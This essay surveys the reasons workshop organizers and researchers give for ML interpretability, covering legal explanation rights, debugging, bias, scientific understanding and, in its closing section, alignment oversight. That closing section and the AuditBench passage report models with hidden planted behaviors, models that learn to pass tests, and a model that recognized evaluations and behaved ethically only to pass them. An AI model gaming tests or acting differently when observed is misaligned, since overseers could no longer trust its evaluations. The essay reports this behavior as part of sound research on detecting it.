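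A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

### Who was right

The ruling supports Selbst and Powles on whether the right exists. The judges relied on an access provision and, like Selbst and Powles, justified it by what people need to contest a decision. Goodman and Flaxman also correctly predicted that people would get a right to explanation, though the Court took more than eight years to confirm it. Wachter and her co-authors were right that Recital 71 could not create the right and that Article 22 does not state it. But they read Article 15 too narrowly, because CK is entitled to know why she received her result, not only how the agency scores people in general.

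The 2017 organizers' warning has proved less accurate. They expected the law to threaten any method that people can't interpret, but the judges accept an explanation that a company can produce by changing a few inputs and rerunning its model. Doshi-Velez and her colleagues had proposed something very similar. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had also supported this type of explanation in a separate 2017 paper, though they didn't think the GDPR required it. Data protection authorities took a similar position in guidelines that they adopted in October 2017 and revised the following February. They told companies to find simple ways to convey the reasons for a decision, and did not ask them to disclose the full algorithm.

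Interpretability researchers can still draw some support from the words "actually applied". A plausible but false post-hoc explanation would not meet this standard, and the agency's talk of equal weighting shows how a company might get away with one. The judges said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it had sent CK and the one it had sent the telephone operator. Rerunning the real model with changed data avoids false explanations, because the answer is true of that model by construction. But often many different changes would reverse a refusal. CK might have qualified with another address or a different age, and the ruling doesn't settle which of these changes the agency would have to tell her about. Researchers can help find the most informative changes, but they don't need to reverse engineer a network to do so.

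The right is also narrow. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, it applies only if a system's output largely determines the decision and the decision has serious effects. It would not cover most of the doctors, judges and executives in the WHI organizers' 2017 argument, as long as they make up their own minds.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that an organization made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human took part in the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person asking must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in the law's Annex III, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, but not those listed under critical infrastructure. It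 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The organization using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An employer might satisfy this by saying that software ranked the applicants, that a manager interviewed only the top ten, and that a missing qualification counted heavily against the person who asked. The employer would need to know something about how the ranking worked, but again would not need to see the model's internals. Article 86 thus covers a wider range of decisions than the GDPR right and may require less information about the model.

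It is less clear when people can use this right. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, set August 2, 2026 as the general date of application, which includes Article 86. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and amended the Act. Legislators did not change Article 86 or the general date, but they postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules include those that classify these systems as high-risk.

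As of late 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not yet apply. A rejected job applicant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems in question, but the employer could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amendment also exempts many systems put on the market before those rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly, so some applicants may have to wait longer. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

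### Regulation in later calls

Later organizers still referred to regulation but became more careful about what it required. In 2019 the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD hosted AIMLAI-XKDD, a joint workshop on interpretable machine learning and explainable data mining. In the call for *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers wrote that opaque systems can raise "legal, ethical and practical concerns". They cited the GDPR, a statement on algorithmic transparency from the computing society ACM, and a set of European recommendations. They wrote that the GDPR "suggests in one of its clauses" that individuals should be able to obtain explanations and challenge decisions.

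"Suggests," the word in ECML PKDD's call, is a fair description of Recital 71 and more accurate than the claim made at NIPS two years earlier. The organizers also avoided predicting that the law would make any method unusable. They wanted automated decision-making to be accountable and trustworthy, and they invited legal, ethical and sociological contributions as well as technical ones. Four grants from EU research programs helped pay for the workshop, which may have given the organizers another reason to mention European policy. The call would still make sense without the GDPR because it raises other concerns, including attacks that trick a model into wrong decisions. The warning about attacks puts the call as a whole at level 1, but the passage on explanations mentions no such harm and scores 0.

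By 2025 regulation had its own workshop at NeurIPS, "Regulatable ML: Towards Bridging the Gaps between Machine Learning Research and Regulations". Himabindu Lakkaraju, who had co-organized the 2019 workshop on debugging models, was one of its organizers. The program entry has no abstract, and the title refers to regulation in general. Explanation is only one of the things a regulator might ask for. The organizers of CogInterp, an interpretability workshop in the same program, gave scientific reasons for their work and mentioned law only as one of the disciplines they hoped to hear from.

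Juan Ramirez and his co-organizers made regulation part of their argument in the abstract for another NeurIPS workshop in 2025, on constrained optimization. In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's settings to make its prediction error as small as possible. In constrained optimization, the developer also rules out settings that break a stated limit, such as a maximum rate of missed diagnoses. The organizers pointed to a growing demand for fairness, safety, robustness and interpretability in areas such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis, "alongside stronger calls for regulation". They argued that developers who train a model this way can show that they comply with a rule by checking that the model stays within the limit.

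In 2017 the NIPS organizers presented interpretability as the way to comply with the law, while Ramirez and his colleagues listed it among the properties that developers may have to guarantee. Some versions of it would work as constraints, such as a cap on the number of factors a model may use. The right that the CJEU recognized is harder to express as a limit on θ, because it depends on what a particular customer can understand. A credit agency could therefore prove that its model satisfies every constraint and still owe CK an explanation of why she was refused a telephone contract costing 10 euros a month.

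## Finding faults and discrimination before deployment

A third reason for interpretability is that it helps developers catch systematic mistakes, including discriminatory ones, before a model affects anyone. CK could contest the telephone operator's decision only after it had refused her, but an engineer who studies a scoring model before anyone uses it may find a fault in time to prevent such refusals. Here the explanation is for the developer, and it succeeds only if she finds faults she would otherwise have missed.

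### The 2019 debugging workshop

Adebayo and colleagues made this argument most directly in their program abstract for Debugging Machine Learning Models, a workshop they organized at ICLR in New Orleans on May 6, 2019. They wrote that "certain safety challenges" limited the use of models that make highly consequential decisions about employment, bail, parole and lending. They described a key challenge as identifying and correcting "systematic patterns of mistakes" before deployment.

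Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's errors are systematic. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 2% of loan applicants, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes nearly all of them on applicants from one neighborhood. Their accuracy is the same, so a developer who checks only accuracy will miss the second model's fault.

The organizers looked to software engineering for a remedy. Programmers have debugging tools and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The organizers conceded that these methods were not foolproof, but said they help people build reliable software and that machine learning had nothing comparable. They proposed combining interpretability, formal verification, visualization, and research on attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. ICLR's *CFP*, the version of the call they sent to mailing lists,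 lists "Debugging via interpretability" as its first topic.

The analogy is imperfect because verifying a program requires a written description of what it should do, and developers often train a model because they can't write one. For example, nobody has an exact specification of a good employee. A model can also reproduce its training examples perfectly and still be wrong for its intended use, without having a bug in the ordinary sense.

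The organizers also asked how to "bound the probability" of a model's failures. Ordinary statistics gives a partial answer. If a tester runs a model on 3,000 randomly chosen cases and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of such cases. But the bound holds only if later cases resemble the test cases and the tester can recognize a failure. Interpretability would be most valuable where one of these conditions doesn't hold.

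"Safety" in this abstract covers unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. The organizers asked what could be said about debugging "different types of biases, including discrimination", and Deborah Raji gave a talk on debugging discriminatory systems. A parole model that repeatedly overrates the danger from one group makes a systematic mistake that harms the people it misjudges. The abstract scores 1 on the explicitness scale because it concerns harmful errors in present uses. The passage on interpretability also scores 1, because it presents interpretable models as a way to detect misclassifications and biased data. The organizers didn't mention more advanced systems, although OpenAI was a sponsor and the same conference had a separate workshop on safe machine learning.

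### The asthma rule

One of the organizers, Rich Caruana, had provided the field's best-known example of a hidden fault. In the mid-1990s he worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Given pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, a network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. Guessing would score 50% on this measure, which is called AUC.

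Another model in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked them about the rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and Caruana (2017) explained in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they probably also noticed breathing trouble early. They got such good care that they died less often than other patients.

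A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had made them look safe. Testing on more patients from the same data couldn't have revealed the problem, because those asthmatics had also received intensive care, and a model would have scored better by rating them as low risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They could have corrected that, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics, but they gave up on the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might recommend treating them at home. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

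For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that was both readable and accurate. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and described each by 46 features such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. It has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

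Here *p* is the patient's predicted probability of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The model adds these contributions, so a doctor can inspect each curve separately. Each extra point in the total more than doubles the predicted odds of death. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a black-box method that pools many decision trees.

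The asthma term was negative, as expected. An expert could set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason. The 1990s project had missed both effects.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the use. Caruana pointed out that an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under present care should leave it in. He also argued that deleting the asthma column wouldn't solve the problem, because a model may learn the same pattern through other features correlated with asthma. He recommended keeping such variables, including race and gender, in a readable model, so that developers can see what the model has learned from them and edit out the bias.

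The example shows more about finding faults than about repairing them. Even finding this one required someone who knew enough medicine to recognize that the rule was odd. The data contained little information about how high the risk would be for asthmatics without intensive care, so an expert who redraws the curve has to rely on judgment.

### Opacity and discrimination in the fairness calls

Researchers studying discrimination had their own workshop series, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). In the abstract for the first workshop, at NeurIPS in 2014, the organizers quoted a White House big data report's concerns about unintended discrimination and an "opaque decision-making environment".

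Later organizers kept the two concerns together. FAT/ML's *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016), for a workshop in New York, begins with the danger of "inadvertently encoding bias into automated decisions". The organizers then reported growing alarm that complexity might reduce the justification for important decisions to "the algorithm made me do it". FAT/ML (2018), for a workshop alongside ICML in Stockholm, also begins with discrimination, but its concern about complexity is that it limits the use of algorithms "in critical applications", such as loan approval and predicting whether someone will reoffend. This concern is close to WHI 2017's argument about trust, whereas the 2016 concern was that nobody could answer for a decision.

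The organizers linked opacity and discrimination with "at the same time" in 2016 and "concurrently" in 2018, and invited work on both, but they didn't claim in either call that opacity causes or hides discrimination. In both years they also asked whether people could achieve accountability without transparency. For some purposes they can, since an auditor can change only an applicant's race and compare the model's answers, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues had proposed for legal explanations. Interpretability helps more when the auditor wants to know why the answers differ, or when nobody has thought of the right comparison. Both calls score 1 overall because of discrimination, but their passages on complexity score 0 because they mention lost justification and limited use, not harmful errors.

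### "Don't debug your black box, replace it"

Cynthia Rudin, the last invited speaker at the 2019 debugging workshop, rejected much of what the others were trying to do. In the abstract of her talk, *Don't debug your black box, replace it*, Rudin (2019) argued that an explanation of a black box can leave people more confused than the black box alone. She wanted developers to use models that people can read from the start, which are "easier to debate and debug".

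Rudin (2018) had set out the argument at length in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which describes an explanation in the usual sense as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a developer looking for faults now has two models to troubleshoot.

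An explanation can also make a model appear to discriminate when it does not. US courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answered that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not.

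Rudin's replacement for COMPAS was a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reported that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these, most defendants' forms will contain an error. The three rules may also be unfair, but anyone can see that the first one treats young men differently from young women and can object to it.

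Rudin warned that explaining black boxes could do "catastrophic harm to society". Her examples were wrongly denied parole, poor bail decisions and a pollution model that rated dirty air as safe. These do not fit level 4, although the phrase sounds like it. The phrase is also absent from the abstract of her talk.

Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as ages and prior arrests. She agreed that deep learning is far more accurate for images, though she thought designers could build some interpretability into the networks. She also allowed that a high-stakes decision might require a complete black box, but she had never found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Since then, recruiters have begun to use language models to screen resumes, and a three-rule model can't process free text. She could reply that employers might use a form instead.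 But the experiment with apartment prices also weakens her case, because people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

### Tests of explanations as debugging tools

Julius Adebayo, another of the workshop's organizers, later tested whether explanations of black boxes help people find bugs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company selling software that recognizes animals. They saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions, and maps of the pixels that had most affected each prediction, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

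Some of the models had planted faults. Participants firmly rejected models that had learned from wrong labels or had a scrambled last layer, but mainly because those models named the wrong breeds. They hardly used the maps. A model that had learned to rely on the background was harder to judge. The maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the wrong part of the picture stood out, but the median ratings were still 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some people recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues cautioned that participants may have relied on the predictions because they could recognize dog breeds themselves. A tester with no medical training couldn't check a model's predictions on X-rays this way.

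People in this study weren't told what to look for, but the follow-up tested the effect of a warning. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. To test whether an explanation could alert someone like her, the researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and warned only some of them about possible false signals. The table gives the median recommendation for a dog-breed model, again from 1 to 5.

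| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of important pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject the faulty model, though all three made them less enthusiastic than people who saw no explanation. With a warning, only the concept method led them to reject it. To use that method, a developer has to name the concept to test, such as "hospital tag", so it only helps her confirm a suspicion she already has. Adebayo and colleagues also found that pixel maps often highlighted a tag even when the model ignored it. A likely reason, according to *Feature salience* (2026), is that explanations follow whatever stands out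 in the input, whether or not it is informative for the task.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers some evidence on the other side. It introduced a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale, and concluded that some may reveal false signals that nobody knew about in advance. But even if an explanation contains the information needed to detect such a signal, people may not be able to use it.

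Newer explanations, written in fluent prose, can make faults harder to find. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. Participants found the model's own reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time and preferred explanations generated independently of it.

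### Bias inside language models

Developers can also work on a model's internals directly, without asking a person to judge an explanation. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models resumes that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate had alone prevented bias. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The bias favored Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications and no sign of the bias.

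Removing names wouldn't have solved this, because the models could infer race from membership in a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks instead edited the activations. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that tracks gender. They then replaced every activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

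where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the edit, every candidate sits at the midpoint. The remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%, including the bias from college membership. Most models lost little of their general ability, although some versions of Google's Gemma 3 scored up to 3.7% lower on a broad knowledge test.

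This is good evidence that interpretability can help developers fix a discriminatory model they can't replace with a few rules. It is weaker evidence that interpretability can help find discrimination, since Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias from outside, by changing resumes and comparing the decisions. *AuditBench* (2026) tested detection directly by having AI agents use various tools to look for 14 kinds of hidden behavior that researchers had trained into 56 language models. Tools for questioning a model from outside worked best overall, while tools that look inside it helped with some of the models. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than accidental faults, because this kind of training can change only a small and readable part of a model's internals.

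## Scientific understanding, of the world and of the model

Workshop organizers have given scientific understanding as a reason for interpretability since 2016, but they have meant two things by it. Some want to learn about the world from a model, such as about crime from a model trained on crime data. Scientists who interpret a model often hope that it has picked up something they don't know yet, whereas the doctors who explained the asthma rule could tell that something was odd because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other organizers want to learn about the model itself, because nobody knows how it does what it does.

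*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls these goals scientific inference and model audit. An auditor is skeptical and checks the model against facts or standards she already has. She may also care about properties of the model that don't correspond to anything in the world, such as its behavior on unrealistic inputs. A scientist who wants to learn about the world has to trust the model and can use only the properties that do correspond to something in the world. The paper recommends several rounds of auditing and improvement before drawing scientific conclusions from a model.

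### Crime prediction and new hypotheses

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, the program abstract for their 2016 NeurIPS workshop, Wilson, Kim and Herlands argued that interpreting models can help us learn about the world. They imagined a complex model that predicts long-range crime activity. Interpreting the structure it has learned could give researchers insight into what drives crime and help governments develop more effective public policy. Researchers might also find that the model predicts well because it has learned how the geometry of crime clusters affects later crime, and they could use this finding to design better models.

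These two benefits require different evidence. To build a better model, researchers only need to know that the shape of a cluster helps predict crime, which they can check on new data. A city that wants to reduce crime needs to know what effect a change would have. Crime records also depend on where the police patrol, so a cluster may partly reflect police attention. Such a cluster could improve a forecast of recorded crime and still be a bad basis for policy. The organizers didn't discuss this difference.

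The abstract scores 0 on the explicitness scale, both as a whole and in its case for interpretability. The organizers used crime as an example but didn't mention any harm from AI. Wilson also circulated the call for the following year's NIPS symposium, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), whose organizers reused the crime example.

"Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning: Now What?", another workshop at NIPS in 2017, went further, arguing that scientists need a detailed understanding of a model before they can build meaningful new hypotheses from it. They must also be able to verify that the model has learned something meaningful, such as a known physical or biological law. Otherwise "even the best predictor is of no use for scientific purposes".

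This claim is too strong, since biologists make heavy use of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, although nobody can fully explain how it arrives at a shape. They can still test the predicted shape by experiment. The organizers' point about hypotheses is more convincing, because a researcher who wants to propose a new relation between two variables has to know which relation the model uses. Their suggested check against known laws can expose a model's mistakes, but it can't confirm a discovery that no known law covers.

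The organizers also argued that developers must make sure a model relies on the right features, because a single wrong prediction can do serious harm in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. They added that engineers can improve their models if they can see biases in the data or compare the strengths of different designs. The point about harmful errors puts the abstract at level 1 on both scores, although its scientific argument alone would score 0. The organizers acknowledged that researchers still had to demonstrate that their methods were useful in practice.

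### Correlated genes

The main objection to learning about the world by interpreting models is that an accurate explanation of a model can still be wrong about the world. This happens easily when features are correlated.

Suppose two genes, A and B, are usually active together, but only B affects how a patient responds to a drug. A researcher trains a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep a few features and give the rest a weight of zero. Because A predicts the response almost as well as B, the model may keep A, drop B, and still predict well. A faithful explanation of that model attributes the prediction to A alone, so a laboratory that acts on it will study the wrong gene.

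Whether an explanation makes this mistake can depend on how it divides credit among features. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It reveals a patient's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. It then averages these changes over every order in which the features could be revealed. For *M* features, one common way to write this is

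*φ*ᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over all the orders, *S* is the set of features revealed before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. Researchers disagree about *v*. One version ignores correlations, so B tells us nothing about A. The other keeps them, so a high value of B makes a high value of A more likely.

Suppose the model's prediction is just the activity of gene A, measured on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and a patient has a value of 1 for both. If correlations count and B comes first, B raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9, and A adds the last 0.1. If A comes first, it adds 1 and B adds nothing. The averages are in the second row.

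| Version | Credit for A (in the model) | Credit for B (the real cause) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores correlations | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps correlations | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested the two versions of the Shapley value in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using gene activity measured in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some noise, so they knew which genes determined the response. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes with each version. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking would, and the version that keeps correlations did better than the one that ignores them.

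The result was the opposite for a bank's loan model. Chen and colleagues had simulated applicants set the features that an explanation ranked highest to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the explanation ignored correlations, because an explanation that accounts for them can rank highly a feature that the model doesn't use, and changing that feature has no effect on the model's output. A refused applicant like CK needs an explanation of the model, even if the model is wrong about the world.

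Keeping correlations only partly solves the biologist's problem. In the example, B still gets less credit than A. The numbers also don't show which gene is the cause, so the ranking is only a list of candidates to test in the laboratory.

A feature can be important to a model without having any statistical relation to the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second sensor is essential to the prediction even though its reading alone contains no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows, for a simple case of this kind, that several explanation methods give the suppressor some importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024)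 points out that changing a suppressor may not affect the outcome in the real world. If the crime model contained a suppressor, a city could spend its budget on something unconnected with crime.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can answer the objection in a particular case by testing their findings outside the model. Been Kim, an organizer of the 2016 complex systems workshop, later took part in a study that did this for chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Kim and their colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal activations for concepts that human players might not know, and chose positions that illustrated each one.

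They then asked four top grandmasters to solve such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in similar ones. All four improved, which suggests that the concepts were about chess and not just quirks of one network. But four players is a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice.

Chess is also an unusually easy case, because its rules are completely known and AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed. Wilson and his co-organizers would have found crime much harder to study, because a city can't replay a year with a different policy.

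### The network as the object of study

The objection about correlated genes does not apply when researchers want to learn about the model itself. If a Lasso model relies on the wrong gene, an explanation that reports this is correct.

ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016) had a practical version of this goal. Deep networks are hard to design and train, and their performance often depends on small initial choices. An engineer can search for good settings automatically, but must complete a full training run to test each design. The organizers argued that visualization could help people understand networks and develop new design principles, by "validating expected behaviors, and exposing the unexpected". Christopher Olah, then at Google and later a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, was an invited speaker. The call mentions no harm and scores 0.

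In 2018, language researchers began BlackboxNLP, a workshop series with a similar aim. It covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and usually meets at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Linzen (2018) sent the first call, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, to a mailing list for linguists in May of that year. He and his co-organizers, Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała, wrote that neural networks had made language systems more accurate, typically "at the cost of our understanding of the system". They wanted to know what representations and computations a network learns, and hoped to borrow methods from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience.

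*The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) reports 76 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups from people at the conference. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) later reviewed the results. The best paper studied how a network keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural, which it must do to choose between "barks" and "bark" several words later. The paper used a small second model, a diagnostic classifier, to read this information from the network's activations. Nudging the activations in the direction that would correct the classifier's mistakes also improved the network's own predictions. This improvement is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy, because it shows that the network uses the information.

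In another study at the workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman showed why a diagnostic classifier's accuracy isn't enough. Their classifier could identify parts of speech quite accurately from an untrained network with random settings. The network's activations still carried traces of the nearby words, and the classifier could learn the parts of speech from those. Alishahi and colleagues reported that the field had no consensus on how to evaluate its methods, and they too warned of plausible but false explanations.

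The call for the second BlackboxNLP workshop (2019) added the topic "How do we know that the analysis is valid?" Validity is still a concern in the 2026 call, which has a special track for papers that try to reproduce well-known results, partly because popular methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

### When "mechanistic interpretability" entered the BlackboxNLP calls

The organizers changed their stated reason very little. BlackboxNLP's *Revealing the content of the neural black box* (2020) and Pinter (2021), in *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*, kept nearly the same paragraph as the first call. BlackboxNLP (2022) rewrote it but still opened with the loss of understanding that had accompanied progress. The new questions included how to define the desirable properties of an interpretable model and how to build models that have them.

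BlackboxNLP's topic lists for 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022 do not include mechanistic interpretability. The surviving page for 2020 has no topic list, but the term was probably absent that year too, since it is missing from the lists before and after. The term appears on the 2022 workshop's site, *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2022), but only in the biography of an invited speaker, Catherine Olsson of the AI company Anthropic.

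BlackboxNLP (2023) then added mechanistic interpretability to its topic list but kept the 2022 rationale almost word for word. BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2024) gives the same rationale and also lists mechanistic interpretability. BlackboxNLP's 2025 call lists it second, after explanation methods such as maps of important words. These calls all score 0.

The abstract for the 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Interpretability and Robustness in Audio, Speech, and Language* warned that an attacker can fool a speech recognizer or a speaker verification system by adding a little specially constructed noise. It said this suggested that what networks learn about language might be superficial, and asked what the models "are really learning". The security concern puts the abstract at level 1 on both scores, but its question was much the same as BlackboxNLP's.

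### Cognitive science for models

By 2025 researchers could study models that hold conversations and solve hard problems, and CogInterp (2025), a NeurIPS workshop, proposed studying them somewhat as psychologists study minds. Behavioral tests show whether a model can do a task, and mechanistic interpretability describes the parts of the network involved. CogInterp focused on the level between the two, the procedure the model follows. For example, a model that answers arithmetic questions correctly may be carrying digits, or it may be combining a rough estimate with a memorized last digit.

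CogInterp's call for papers invited work on how models behave, what algorithms they use, and how their abilities develop during training. It also separated the two kinds of scientific understanding more clearly than any earlier call. The organizers wanted to use what scientists know about minds to explain models, and they described experiments on AI models that aim to further "our understanding of the human mind" as potentially out of scope. Even so, one talk in CogInterp's *Workshop Schedule* was on interpretable models that "discover cognitive strategies". The overview and call mention no harm, so CogInterp also scores 0.

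### A reason that needs no harm

The BlackboxNLP organizers based their case on only two premises, that people rely on neural networks and that they don't understand them. That is reason enough for a scientist to study the networks. A linguist, for example, can ask how a translation system handles grammar without first showing that the system is dangerous.

People with different views of AI can share this reason. A researcher who fears that advanced AI will escape human control wants to know what goes on inside a network, and so does one who thinks language models are shallow and expects to find only a collection of tricks. Both can run the same experiment on singular and plural subjects and agree on the result. This shared interest helps explain why workshops with very different participants can use similar words. ICML's program entry for the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop gives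 the aim as understanding networks' "learned algorithms and internal structure", a phrase that would fit easily into a BlackboxNLP call.

Curiosity gives researchers no way to decide what to study first, or when an explanation is good enough. By the standard of the trust argument, an explanation fails if it doesn't help doctors make better decisions. There is no such test for an account of how a network handles plurals, which may be one reason the BlackboxNLP community has found evaluation so hard.

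The CogInterp organizers gave two examples of research that might be out of scope. One was finding neurons that respond to prominent monuments, because it concerns a narrow skill. The other was identifying the mechanisms by which a model refuses unsafe requests, because it isn't motivated by explaining the model's cognition. A researcher who worries about misuse would make research on refusal mechanisms a high priority.

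## Alignment, deception detection and oversight: the argument and its evidence

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk had a dangerous fault, but it would have rated them the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Some AI researchers worry that a capable model might pursue a goal its developers never intended, recognize when they are testing it, and behave well until the tests are over. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model, so these researchers want to look inside it.

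The reasons in this section concern alignment and oversight. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and may or may not deceive people about it. Oversight is people's ability to check, correct and stop the system.

### Why good behavior may not be enough

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares training a language model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions but don't design the mechanisms that result, so they can observe what a model does without knowing what goal it has learned. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write correct code, or only code that passes the tests. The two look identical until a case comes up that the tests don't cover.

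Developers can add more test cases, but this helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in other tasks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recounts that when Amodei's company, Anthropic, tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

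A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a way around this. The researchers took two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and compared the activations that each produced. They then subtracted the difference while the model was taking the alignment tests:

*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*_test − *h*_real)

Here *h* is the model's activation at some point in the network, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. Researchers call the difference in brackets a steering vector. With this edit, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The true rate could be higher, because the edit only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers ruling these out a core difficulty. But the developers learned by working on the model's internals that 0% was clearly wrong.

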